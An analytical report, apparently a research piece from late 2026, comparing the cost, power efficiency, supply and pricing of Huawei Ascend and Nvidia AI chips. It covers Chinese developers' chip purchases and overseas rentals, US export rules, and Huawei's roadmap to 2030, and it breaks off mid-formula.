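America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The IEA's figures imply slightly more, over $700 billion for the largest technology companies. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expect Chinese companies to spend $147 billion on AI in 2027, less than Amazon alone, The Daily Star reports. The American figure for 2026 is more than four times the Chinese figure for 2027.

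Lower construction costs should let Chinese companies get more buildings and power equipment for their money, but chips are the most expensive part of an AI data center. According to the article in The Daily Star, China's slower construction of data centers is a sign that American export controls are still limiting it. The spending gap is therefore partly a result of the chip shortage. At $20,000 each, all 1.5 million Ascend chips made in 2026 would cost $30 billion, a fifth of what Bernstein expects Chinese companies to spend in 2027.

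## Performance per watt and total cost of ownership

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 for the same amount of arithmetic. China's cheaper power doesn't make up the difference, and even free power wouldn't make Huawei's system cheaper per unit of arithmetic, because most of the cost is hardware. The Chinese state could easily afford the extra cost at today's volumes, but covering it wouldn't increase the supply of chips.

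### Arithmetic per watt

Patel and colleagues estimate that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kW and a GB200 NVL72 draws 145 kW, including CPUs and networking. In BF16, this gives:

CloudMatrix 384: 300 PFLOP/s ÷ 559 kW = 0.54 TFLOP/s per watt

GB200 NVL72: 180 PFLOP/s ÷ 145 kW = 1.24 TFLOP/s per watt

The second figure is 2.3 times the first. The gap is smaller for memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system needs 1.8 times as much power for each terabyte per second of bandwidth and 1.1 times as much for each terabyte of capacity. Decode depends mostly on bandwidth, so its power penalty should be lower than that of training.

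The original article by Patel and colleagues gives the arithmetic gap as 2.5 in its text and 2.6 in its subtitle. The 2.5 follows from a higher power estimate of about 600 kW, 4.1 times the Nvidia rack's. Neither power estimate produces 2.6.

The next table adds two other systems with published power figures. Arithmetic is in TFLOP/s per watt.

| System | Power | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
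| CloudMatrix 384 | 559 kW | 0.54 | 1.04 | none |
| Atlas 950 cabinet, 64 chips | up to 100 kW | – | at least 0.59 | at least 1.14 |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 10.6 kW | 0.75 | 1.50 | none |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 1.24 | 2.48 | 4.97 |

The CloudMatrix needs about 40 per cent more power than H200 servers to do the same amount of computation, although the H200 computes no faster than Nvidia's 2022 chip.

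The Atlas figures come from Huawei's specification for one cabinet, which lists a maximum power supply of 100 kW. The cabinet may draw much less. It would have to draw less than 57 kW to beat the CloudMatrix in eight-bit arithmetic per watt, and only 24 kW to match the GB200. The latter seems very unlikely, since it would leave 370 watts per accelerator with the CPUs included. The specification also lists only 58.8 PFLOP/s in FP8 for the 64 chips, 8 per cent less than the rate Xu announced, and 96 GB of memory per chip.

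According to Zuhair, in *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese chips were 30 to 50 per cent less power-efficient than a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. They would therefore need 1.4 to 2 times as much power for the same work. The comparison probably refers to producing tokens, because the H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's arithmetic speed but 25 per cent more memory bandwidth.

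### Nvidia's figures

Nvidia claims far larger improvements than these. Its *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* credits the GB300 rack with up to 25 times the performance per watt of the previous generation, Hopper, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 20 times on one other model and 10 on another. On paper, the GB200 does only 1.7 times as much BF16 arithmetic per watt as the H200, a Hopper chip, or 3.3 times as much if the GB200 uses four-bit numbers and the H200 uses eight-bit ones.

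Nvidia took its data from SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, so the measurements may well be sound. But the "up to" figure is the most favourable point on a curve, and software accounts for much of the change. Nvidia reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by as much as five times in one month. It also attributes part of the gain over Hopper to joining 72 chips instead of eight. Huawei's supernodes already join hundreds, so that part of the gain wouldn't be an advantage over them.

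Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. Nvidia doesn't compare Rubin with Huawei's chips, and multiplying 5.4 by the 2.3 above wouldn't give a reliable comparison, because it would combine a seller's claim about one workload with a ratio of peak speeds. Even so, the efficiency gap is probably growing.

### What a unit of computing costs

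Electricity is only one part of the total cost of ownership. A simple model is

cost per unit of compute = (hardware ÷ lifetime + building + power × overhead × electricity price) ÷ (peak × utilisation)

The first bracket contains yearly costs. Overhead is the extra power for cooling and electrical losses.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* lists a CloudMatrix at about $8 million, a figure that TrendForce traces to the *Financial Times*, and a GB200 NVL72 at about $2.6 million. Construction costs about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. Industrial electricity averages 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States.

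Dividing the hardware's price by its lifetime would leave out the cost of capital. In a model of a large American data center, Epoch AI instead charges 24 per cent of the hardware's price and 13 per cent of the building's cost each year, which covers both wear and financing. It puts the overhead at 14 per cent. If a CloudMatrix runs at full power all year, its yearly costs are:

- Hardware: $8 million × 0.24 = $1.92 million.
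- Building: 559 kW × 1.14 = 637 kW, and 0.637 MW × $6 million × 0.13 = $0.50 million.
- Electricity: 637 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = $0.33 million.

The total is $2.75 million a year for 300 PFLOP/s. The table divides this annual cost by peak BF16 throughput and does the same for the Nvidia rack.

| Yearly cost per PFLOP/s | CloudMatrix in China | GB200 in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
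| Hardware | $6,400 | $3,467 | 1.85 |
| Building | $1,657 | $1,194 | 1.39 |
| Electricity | $1,116 | $724 | 1.54 |
| Total | $9,173 | $5,385 | 1.70 |

China's cost advantages disappear when measured per unit of computation. A megawatt of data center capacity costs 40 per cent less to build in China and electricity is a third cheaper, but a Chinese operator needs 2.3 times as many megawatts for the same computation.

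The cost gap widens if the Chinese system also runs at lower utilisation. Suppose the CloudMatrix trains at 30 per cent of its peak and the Nvidia rack at 40 per cent. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, would then cost $9.7 million on the CloudMatrix and $4.3 million on Nvidia's system. These figures cover only the successful run. A large company could afford even the higher figure for one model of this size.

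Electricity makes up 12 per cent of the Chinese total and 13 per cent of the American one. The true shares are probably lower, because real systems don't draw full power all year. Epoch AI's model uses an average of 71 per cent of full power, and its inputs imply that electricity is about 7 per cent of the cost. In that model, a gigawatt of GB200 racks costs $8.5 billion a year. Free electricity would save about $0.6 billion of this, and keeping the servers for seven years would save $1.5 billion.

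### Checking the model against others

The price of the Nvidia rack is uncertain. The calculation above gives $1.54 per GB200 chip per hour, but SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives an ownership cost of $1.86 for a very large cloud company in July 2026. Epoch AI's model, which also includes maintenance, staff, land and taxes, gives about $1.95. Using SemiAnalysis's figure, the CloudMatrix is 41 per cent more expensive per unit of arithmetic than the Nvidia rack, rather than 70 per cent.

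ChinaTalk compared the costs of two 400 MW sites, one American and one Chinese, over three years. Its figures add up to about $10.4 billion for the American site and $6.9 billion for the Chinese one. However, the Chinese site can run only 520 CloudMatrix systems, while the American site can run 2,154 Nvidia racks and has 2.5 times the peak computing performance. Performance per watt therefore matters where a grid connection limits the size of a site, even if electricity is nearly free.

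Per unit of peak arithmetic, ChinaTalk's Chinese site costs 66 per cent more, close to the result above, as expected from the same system prices. By ChinaTalk's own measure of performance, the difference is only about 30 per cent. ChinaTalk assumes that training does 200 operations for each byte a chip reads from memory, so memory bandwidth limits both systems. That implies 82 per cent utilisation for the CloudMatrix and 64 per cent for the GB200. Both figures are much higher than real training runs achieve, and the assumption favours Huawei.

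ChinaTalk's figures imply that a Chinese site using Nvidia's H200 would cost 75 per cent more per unit of computing than the American site, although ChinaTalk concludes that the two would get a similar amount of computing per dollar. The H200s and their network would cost $13.8 billion, bringing the Chinese site's total to $16.6 billion. The H200 is still attractive because it would give the site 77 per cent more computing than the CloudMatrix, by ChinaTalk's measure, and because Chinese buyers wouldn't have to wait for Huawei to make the chips.

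### The break-even price of electricity

If electricity were the only cost, China would break even at 3.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is the American price of 9 cents divided by 2.3. Fortune (2026) gives 5 cents as about the lowest price in Ningxia and Gansu, so even there the electricity for the same amount of computation costs 28 per cent more than in the United States.

Weijin Research reached a similar result in an article translated by ruima in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, using a subsidised Chinese power price of 5.6 cents and an American price of 9.1 cents. At those prices, electricity per operation costs about 140 per cent as much in China as in the United States. One passage in the translation has "140% more", a much larger gap than the figures support.

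Once hardware and buildings are included, even free electricity would not make the CloudMatrix as cheap as the Nvidia rack. It would still cost $8,057 a year per PFLOP/s, 50 per cent more than the Nvidia rack costs with electricity included. To match the Nvidia rack's cost, the CloudMatrix's operator would have to be paid 14 cents for every kilowatt-hour it used, or 8 cents at SemiAnalysis's higher cost for Nvidia's system. Alternatively, the two would cost the same if the American electricity price rose from 9 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 56 cents.

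The CloudMatrix's relative cost depends on what the operator needs. Per unit of memory bandwidth, it costs 33 per cent more than the Nvidia rack, or only 10 per cent more using SemiAnalysis's figure. The second estimate gives a positive break-even electricity price of about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Per terabyte of memory, the CloudMatrix is at least 20 per cent cheaper. So China's cost disadvantage is greatest in training and prefill, and much smaller for serving models that need a lot of memory or bandwidth.

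Al Jazeera reports that most Chinese data centers are still in and around the big eastern cities, so many operators don't get the cheapest power, which is in western China. Fortune puts electricity in Beijing and Shanghai at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, which looks high next to ChinaTalk's national average of 6 cents. If Fortune's figure is right, a CloudMatrix there costs 2.4 times as much as the American system per unit of arithmetic, and electricity is 37 per cent of its total cost.

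The hardware's price matters more than any of these electricity prices. With power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the CloudMatrix would match the Nvidia rack if it cost $3.3 million instead of $8 million.

### Chip prices in 2026

Huawei's prices have risen. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), the company was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for an Ascend 950DT card in September, before the chip's release. That was 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, depending on the contract. The July price was therefore about $25,000 to $31,000, already above the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

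The same sources said the prices of older chips had risen since the start of the year, with the 950PR going from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 and a 910C board from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent in two months, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. All of this comes from three people Reuters didn't name, and none of the four companies responded to its requests for comment.

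The table shows the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B300 as a multiple of that of Huawei's chips, so a figure below 1 favours Huawei. It uses Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for the B300 and converts yuan prices at September's exchange rate. The 910C's eight-bit figure is for INT8.

| Ascend chip and price | 8-bit arithmetic | FP4 arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, $20,000 (assumed) | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
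| 950DT, $37,300 (September) | 4.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 950PR, $8,900 (start of 2026) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 950PR, $11,900 (September) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 910C, $13,400 (start of 2026) | 1.0 | – | 0.8 |
| 910C, $16,400 (September) | 1.2 | – | 1.0 |

At the price Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT offered as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. At the September price, it offers only about half as much, even though bandwidth is its main advantage over the 950PR.

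At the start of 2026, the 950PR and 910C both offered as much eight-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300. Blablová and Rahman similarly observe that Chinese hardware has historically been competitive in cost per unit of compute, but available only in smaller quantities. Buyers can't always choose these chips, however, because the 950PR's slow memory limits its decode performance and the 910C depends on Huawei's shrinking stock of foreign memory.

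Prices of single chips also make Huawei look cheaper than it is. At the January price, the 384 boards in a CloudMatrix cost about $5.2 million, so roughly a third of the $8 million system price covers everything else, including the optical network. The $40,000 price for the B300 may be too high, since ChinaTalk's price for a whole GB200 rack is equivalent to $36,000 per chip, including CPUs and networking. If Huawei passed the full September increase in board prices on to CloudMatrix buyers, the system would cost about $9.1 million, and its cost disadvantage per unit of arithmetic would grow from 70 to 87 per cent.

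### Why the prices rose

Reuters' sources blamed the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. This is a good explanation for the 950DT, because memory at grey-market prices could make up much of the card's price.

Memory costs are a weaker explanation for the price increases of the 950PR and 910C. The 950PR probably uses a slower and cheaper kind of memory, yet its price rose by a third. Huawei bought most of the 910C's memory before the export controls, so recent memory prices hardly affect what those boards cost to make. Ordinary memory also became more expensive, but Huawei probably raised prices partly because it can't meet demand and many Chinese customers have few alternatives.

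Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in June 2026 that the company expected memory to remain scarce beyond 2027 because new factories take so long to build.

### If the state ignores the cost

Some people think these costs matter little because the Chinese government regards AI chips as strategic and will pay whatever they cost. The government could afford to do this at present volumes. Covering the full cost difference between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's system for all the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026 would take roughly $3 billion a year. Many buyers also have no cheaper alternative, because they can't legally get Nvidia's best systems. Tom's Hardware expects power consumption to be "the last thing" CloudMatrix customers care about.

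High chip prices also burden China less than they burden the buyer. When Alibaba pays Huawei more for a chip, most of the extra money stays in China and can fund new factories and better designs. China does lose the money that goes to smugglers and foreign memory makers.

But paying the difference doesn't increase the supply, which depends mainly on memory. To increase it, the state would have to pay to expand memory factories, which takes years, or outbid other buyers for smuggled memory. Covering the difference would also cost much more if supply were no longer the limit. Matching one year of Nvidia's output at the CloudMatrix's costs would cost about $86 billion a year more than using Nvidia's systems, well over half of what Bernstein expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2027.

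Lin Boqiang, an energy specialist at Xiamen University, is more optimistic. Lin told The Economist that China's power advantage should more than make up for its weaker chips by the late 2020s, and that "all we have to do is keep building". But electricity is such a small part of the total cost that closing the cost gap would require much cheaper hardware or much better efficiency. China would also need many more chips to match total computing power.

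Ignoring cost can also make computing more expensive by lowering utilisation, as in the overbuilding that The Strategist criticises. Howard Yu of IMD business school told Al Jazeera that Beijing's own estimates put utilisation at 20 to 30 per cent. Leaving aside the electricity saved while idle, a cluster that is busy a quarter of the time costs twice as much per useful operation as one busy half the time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also told Al Jazeera that some Chinese developers combine different kinds of chips in one cluster, which makes AI work harder to run, and that inexperienced builders have produced poor data centres.

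Chinese cloud companies want customers abroad, where they have to compete on price with companies that use Nvidia's chips. Weijin Research doubts that subsidies alone can sustain an advantage there, and thinks China will have to rely more on efficient models and chips. Beijing could also subsidise foreign customers, but it would be paying for other countries' computing while its own developers are short of chips.

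## What Chinese AI developers buy and rent

Chinese companies order Nvidia's H200s and rent its Blackwells in Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if clusters of Huawei's Ascends were a full substitute. They also buy about as many Ascends as Huawei can deliver. These choices are useful evidence because the companies know better than outsiders how each chip performs on their own work. But the US and Chinese governments both restrict what the companies can buy, so market shares mostly reflect policy and supply.

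### Nvidia's shrinking share

Before the American controls, Nvidia claimed 95 per cent of the Chinese market. In 2025 it still delivered more than half the AI chips sold there, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

| Maker | Chips delivered in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
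| T-Head (Alibaba) | 256,000 | 6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese makers | about 350,000 | 9% |

The chips in these counts differ greatly in performance. ChinaTalk found only about 1.5 million legal imports of the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China, over its entire time on sale, so IDC's 2.2 million for a single year probably includes many smaller cards. Even if all 2.2 million had been H20s, they would have provided about 330,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with roughly 540,000 from Huawei's chips. They would, however, have had about four times as much total memory bandwidth as Huawei's.

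Huawei overtook Nvidia in legal AI chip sales in China in 2026. It expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. In September, Huawei's Xu said that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Ascend's should already have passed it, based on the data Huawei could collect. Huawei did not publish a market share figure or its method, according to the Chinese site Huxiu.

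Nvidia's accounts make the claim plausible. Its licensed sales to China were less than $0.9 billion in the quarter to July (under 1 per cent of its data-center revenue) and $2.4 billion in the quarter to October. Together, that is little more than 25 per cent of what Huawei expects for the year. But Xu's comparison can't include most smuggled chips and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

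### A sold-out market under political pressure

Xu also said that Huawei was far from meeting demand within China, and urged its suppliers to work faster and produce more. The 950PR was on sale only in small quantities, which casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 950PRs for 2026. Xu expected volume deliveries of 950DT supernodes to begin around the end of the year. Richard Yu, another Huawei executive, said that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the older 910C had sold out by August, though domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200.

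When Huawei can sell every available Ascend chip, its market share depends on how many it can make and how many Nvidia chips the US and Chinese governments allow into China. That share doesn't show which chip customers would choose if they could buy either.

The American and Chinese governments have both pushed Chinese AI developers towards Huawei. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China from April to July 2025. After it lifted the block, Beijing told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025) describes officials pressing technology companies to give up the chips Nvidia designed for China. Bernstein analysts believe Chinese authorities want domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 per cent of demand. Some provinces also offer cheap electricity only to data centers that use Chinese chips.

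Tencent's behaviour shows why public statements are a poor guide to what Chinese developers buy and rent. In September 2025, a day after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, the company said it had "fully adapted" its infrastructure to domestic hardware, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). That may well be true, but Tencent evidently still wanted Nvidia's chips. Three months later it agreed to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan, and in August 2026 it was one of the first two companies to receive H200s.

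### What happened to the H200

Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced this on 17 November 2026 and said the company had no current plans to ship more. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who has since returned as chief executive, defended licensed sales to congressional committees in early December, but Nvidia does not appear to have announced any new shipments.

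The Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 chips case by case in January, and Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers. But American rules required the buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

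Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first ones in August. Each buyer's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Hong Kong was a convenient place to put them, since American export law treats it as part of China and Beijing's restrictions apply to the mainland. But Hong Kong can't supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

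Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Those 600,000 would draw about 800 MW, not counting cooling, and provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Licensed sales of at most $3.3 billion through October would come to only $5,500 per chip, even if none had reached the mainland. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or there are far fewer chips.

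Nvidia's filing with American regulators is better evidence about demand. In it, the company said that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). So Beijing's refusal doesn't mean that Chinese developers had no use for the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. That policy makes sense as long as officials expect Chinese chips to improve.

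### Which chips do which work

Chinese developers use domestic chips heavily for inference and have mostly kept Nvidia chips for training their best models. The table shows what is known about some of the larger developers.

| Company | Chinese chips | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Serves V4.1 Flash; did part of V4 Flash's training | Probably pre-trained V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | Makes its own and has ordered Ascends | Trained its latest language models in Southeast Asia |
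| ByteDance | Has ordered Ascends and buys from Iluvatar CoreX | Trained its latest language models in Southeast Asia; received H200s |
| Tencent | Has ordered Ascends | Rents B200s in Japan; received H200s |
| Meituan | Trained LongCat-2.0 | – |

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. It doesn't describe the signs, and at least one good model, Meituan's, was trained on Chinese chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place outside China.

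This division fits the measurements, in which the Ascend 950DT compares better with Nvidia's chips in decode than in work limited by arithmetic. It also reflects what Huawei had to sell, since its main new product for most of 2026 was the 950PR, which is not meant for training. Companies may train more on Ascends once they can buy the 950DT in quantity. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends in 2025 is a reason for caution, but it involved older chips and software.

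Moving to Ascend is also becoming easier. On 30 September DeepSeek released programming tools including TileKernels, which lets developers call routines for Nvidia and Ascend chips through the same Python interface. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon says that leading laboratories depend much less on CUDA than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia also warned investors in August that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers. Some of the preference for Nvidia therefore comes from past investment in its software, and could fade even if the hardware gap remains.

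### Why companies rent abroad

Renting chips abroad gives Chinese companies access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import even under the H200 arrangement. These chips are available sooner than Huawei's, run existing CUDA code and come with Nvidia's support. Using them abroad also complies with Beijing's instruction to keep Nvidia hardware out of domestic data centers. Southeast Asia has large new data centers. ChinaTalk's count suggests that rented chips are China's largest source of compute.

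Renting Nvidia's chips may cost these companies no more than buying Ascends. Tencent's contract in Japan comes to $80,000 per B200. Matching one B200 in FP8 arithmetic takes 4.5 Ascend 950DTs, which would cost about $168,000 at September's prices, before networking and power. For decode, two or three Ascends might be enough, at roughly the same cost as the contract. So the rentals show that Ascends are a poor substitute for Blackwells at today's prices and delivery times, but not that a large enough Ascend cluster couldn't do the work.

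The US government has now moved to close this route. At the Senate hearing where Huang testified on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, called Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rule that took effect two weeks earlier requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China.

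Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the licence threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s, added up across linked data centers. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the threshold. Operators that already provide more than the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

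The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. That is four to five times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. Some of the lost sales would be to customers with no Chinese clients, but the forecast suggests that more of the Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips has moved abroad than has disappeared.

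### Shortages and rationing

Several developers have said that they are short of computing power, including MiniMax, whose founder called it the biggest constraint on building M4:

- DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, says that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it.
- In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American rivals could put enormous computing power into research, while Alibaba's team used most of its own to meet customers' demand.
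- Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service the same month because it was short of capacity, and raised the price in February.

ByteDance's purchases also suggest that it lacks easy access to better chips. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that Iluvatar CoreX, one of China's smaller chip designers, has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips and has handed over some that it had meant to use itself. If these chips perform as ChinaTalk rates Iluvatar's earlier ones, all 100,000 would provide about half the computing power of Tencent's 15,000 B200s. If ByteDance could easily get better chips, it would be unlikely to take on another supplier's software for so little computing power.

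American developers also limit usage and complain of shortages, so rationing alone doesn't prove that Chinese chips are inadequate. Developers may blame hardware for weaknesses that have other causes. But Lin specifically says that when chips are scarce, serving customers takes capacity away from the experiments that lead to better models.

### The three-month lag

Chinese models are nevertheless close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Chinese developers have done this with much less compute, which might suggest that their hardware is good enough.

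The main problem with this argument is that many of the leading Chinese models were probably trained on Nvidia chips. A small lag therefore reflects what Chinese developers can achieve with smuggled, imported and rented American hardware as well as their own, and can't show how they would do with Ascend chips alone.

Hardware is also only one influence on the lag. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind in the same calculation, although Amazon has far more compute than any Chinese developer. Good researchers and efficient methods evidently matter a great deal. A follower can also reach a given level with much less computing than the first developer to get there, by learning from published research and training on the outputs of stronger models, a practice called distillation.

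Waiting three months saves little compute by itself. If the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell threefold each year, a developer three months behind would still need about three-quarters as much compute as the leader. The largest documented training runs on Ascend chips may have used a fortieth or less of the compute in a frontier run. Distillation, better methods, American chips and benchmarks that don't measure some of the leaders' advantages must account for most of the gap between those two fractions.

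A benchmark score doesn't measure how many people a developer can serve or how many experiments it can run. A country could have one model near the frontier and still lack the chips to deploy it widely.

The lag does count against the view that export controls have crippled Chinese AI. LongCat-2.0 is better evidence of what domestic hardware can do, because Meituan trained it on Chinese chips and reported a coding score close to GPT-5.5's. If the new American rule cuts off most rented Blackwell chips, the models that Chinese developers train in 2027 will be a much cleaner test of that hardware.

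## Forecasts to 2030

If the new American rule cuts off rented Blackwell chips, Chinese developers will depend more on what Huawei can make. Huawei has improved its plans since 2025, but the most detailed forecasts still put it far behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. In the fastest expansion Epoch AI tested, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2030. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

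### The two roadmaps

In September 2026 Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, moved up the schedule for the next Ascend generation. The 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The table's figures for the 960 and later Ascend chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The Rubin Ultra row uses Epoch AI's median estimate, with FP8 performance assumed to be half of FP4 performance.

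| Chip | Release | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | FP4 (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
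| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027–28 | about 19 | 38 | 256 | 31 |

Most of the improvement over the 2025 roadmap is in four-bit (FP4) arithmetic. Shilov (2026) notes in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 rate is double what Huawei had led people to expect. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the 970 was to have 4 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 8 in FP4. Its FP4 rate has since risen by three-quarters, while its FP8 rate has fallen by a tenth.

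Huawei's lag behind Nvidia depends on the number format. In FP4, the 970 would roughly match the B300, which Nvidia began shipping in 2025, so the lag would be about three years. In FP8, the 970 would still be slower than the B200 from late 2024.

Epoch AI made its forecast before the revision. It expected that in 2027 Rubin would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best chip, which for most of the year would have been the 950. The 960DT would halve that ratio and cut Rubin's lead in memory bandwidth from 5.5 times to 2.3 times.

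Releasing the 960DT earlier doesn't give Huawei more total compute while memory limits production. The HBM in one 960DT would be enough for three 96 GB 950DTs, which together do 50 per cent more FP8 arithmetic than the 960DT and have 25 per cent more bandwidth. The earlier release may also depend on foreign memory, since Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory.

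The Atlas 960, a supernode with 4,096 of the 960 chips, reaches 8 EFLOP/s in FP8, matching a full Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips. The 2025 design had 15,488 chips and was meant to reach 30 EFLOP/s, according to Converge Digest. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still mentions clusters of that size reaching 120 EFLOP/s, which is consistent with the 960PR's FP4 rate.

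王 (2026), in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布*, writes that technicians can replace a failed optical engine in the Atlas 960, which is usually impossible when the optics share a package with a switch chip. 王 gives the third quarter of 2027 for the liquid-cooled version, while 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*, gives the third quarter for the air-cooled version and the fourth for the liquid-cooled one.

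Nvidia has had setbacks too. Its denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed, and it may cut Rubin Ultra's memory from a planned 1 TB to as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive. The next generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to stack at least two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, and thinks its scale-up domain could grow to 1,152 chips. TSMC also plans to increase the amount of silicon its packages can hold from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

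### Epoch AI's production model

Epoch AI assumes that HBM will limit Huawei's output through 2028. Its model amounts to

compute per year = HBM wafers × usable memory per wafer × company's share × compute per gigabyte

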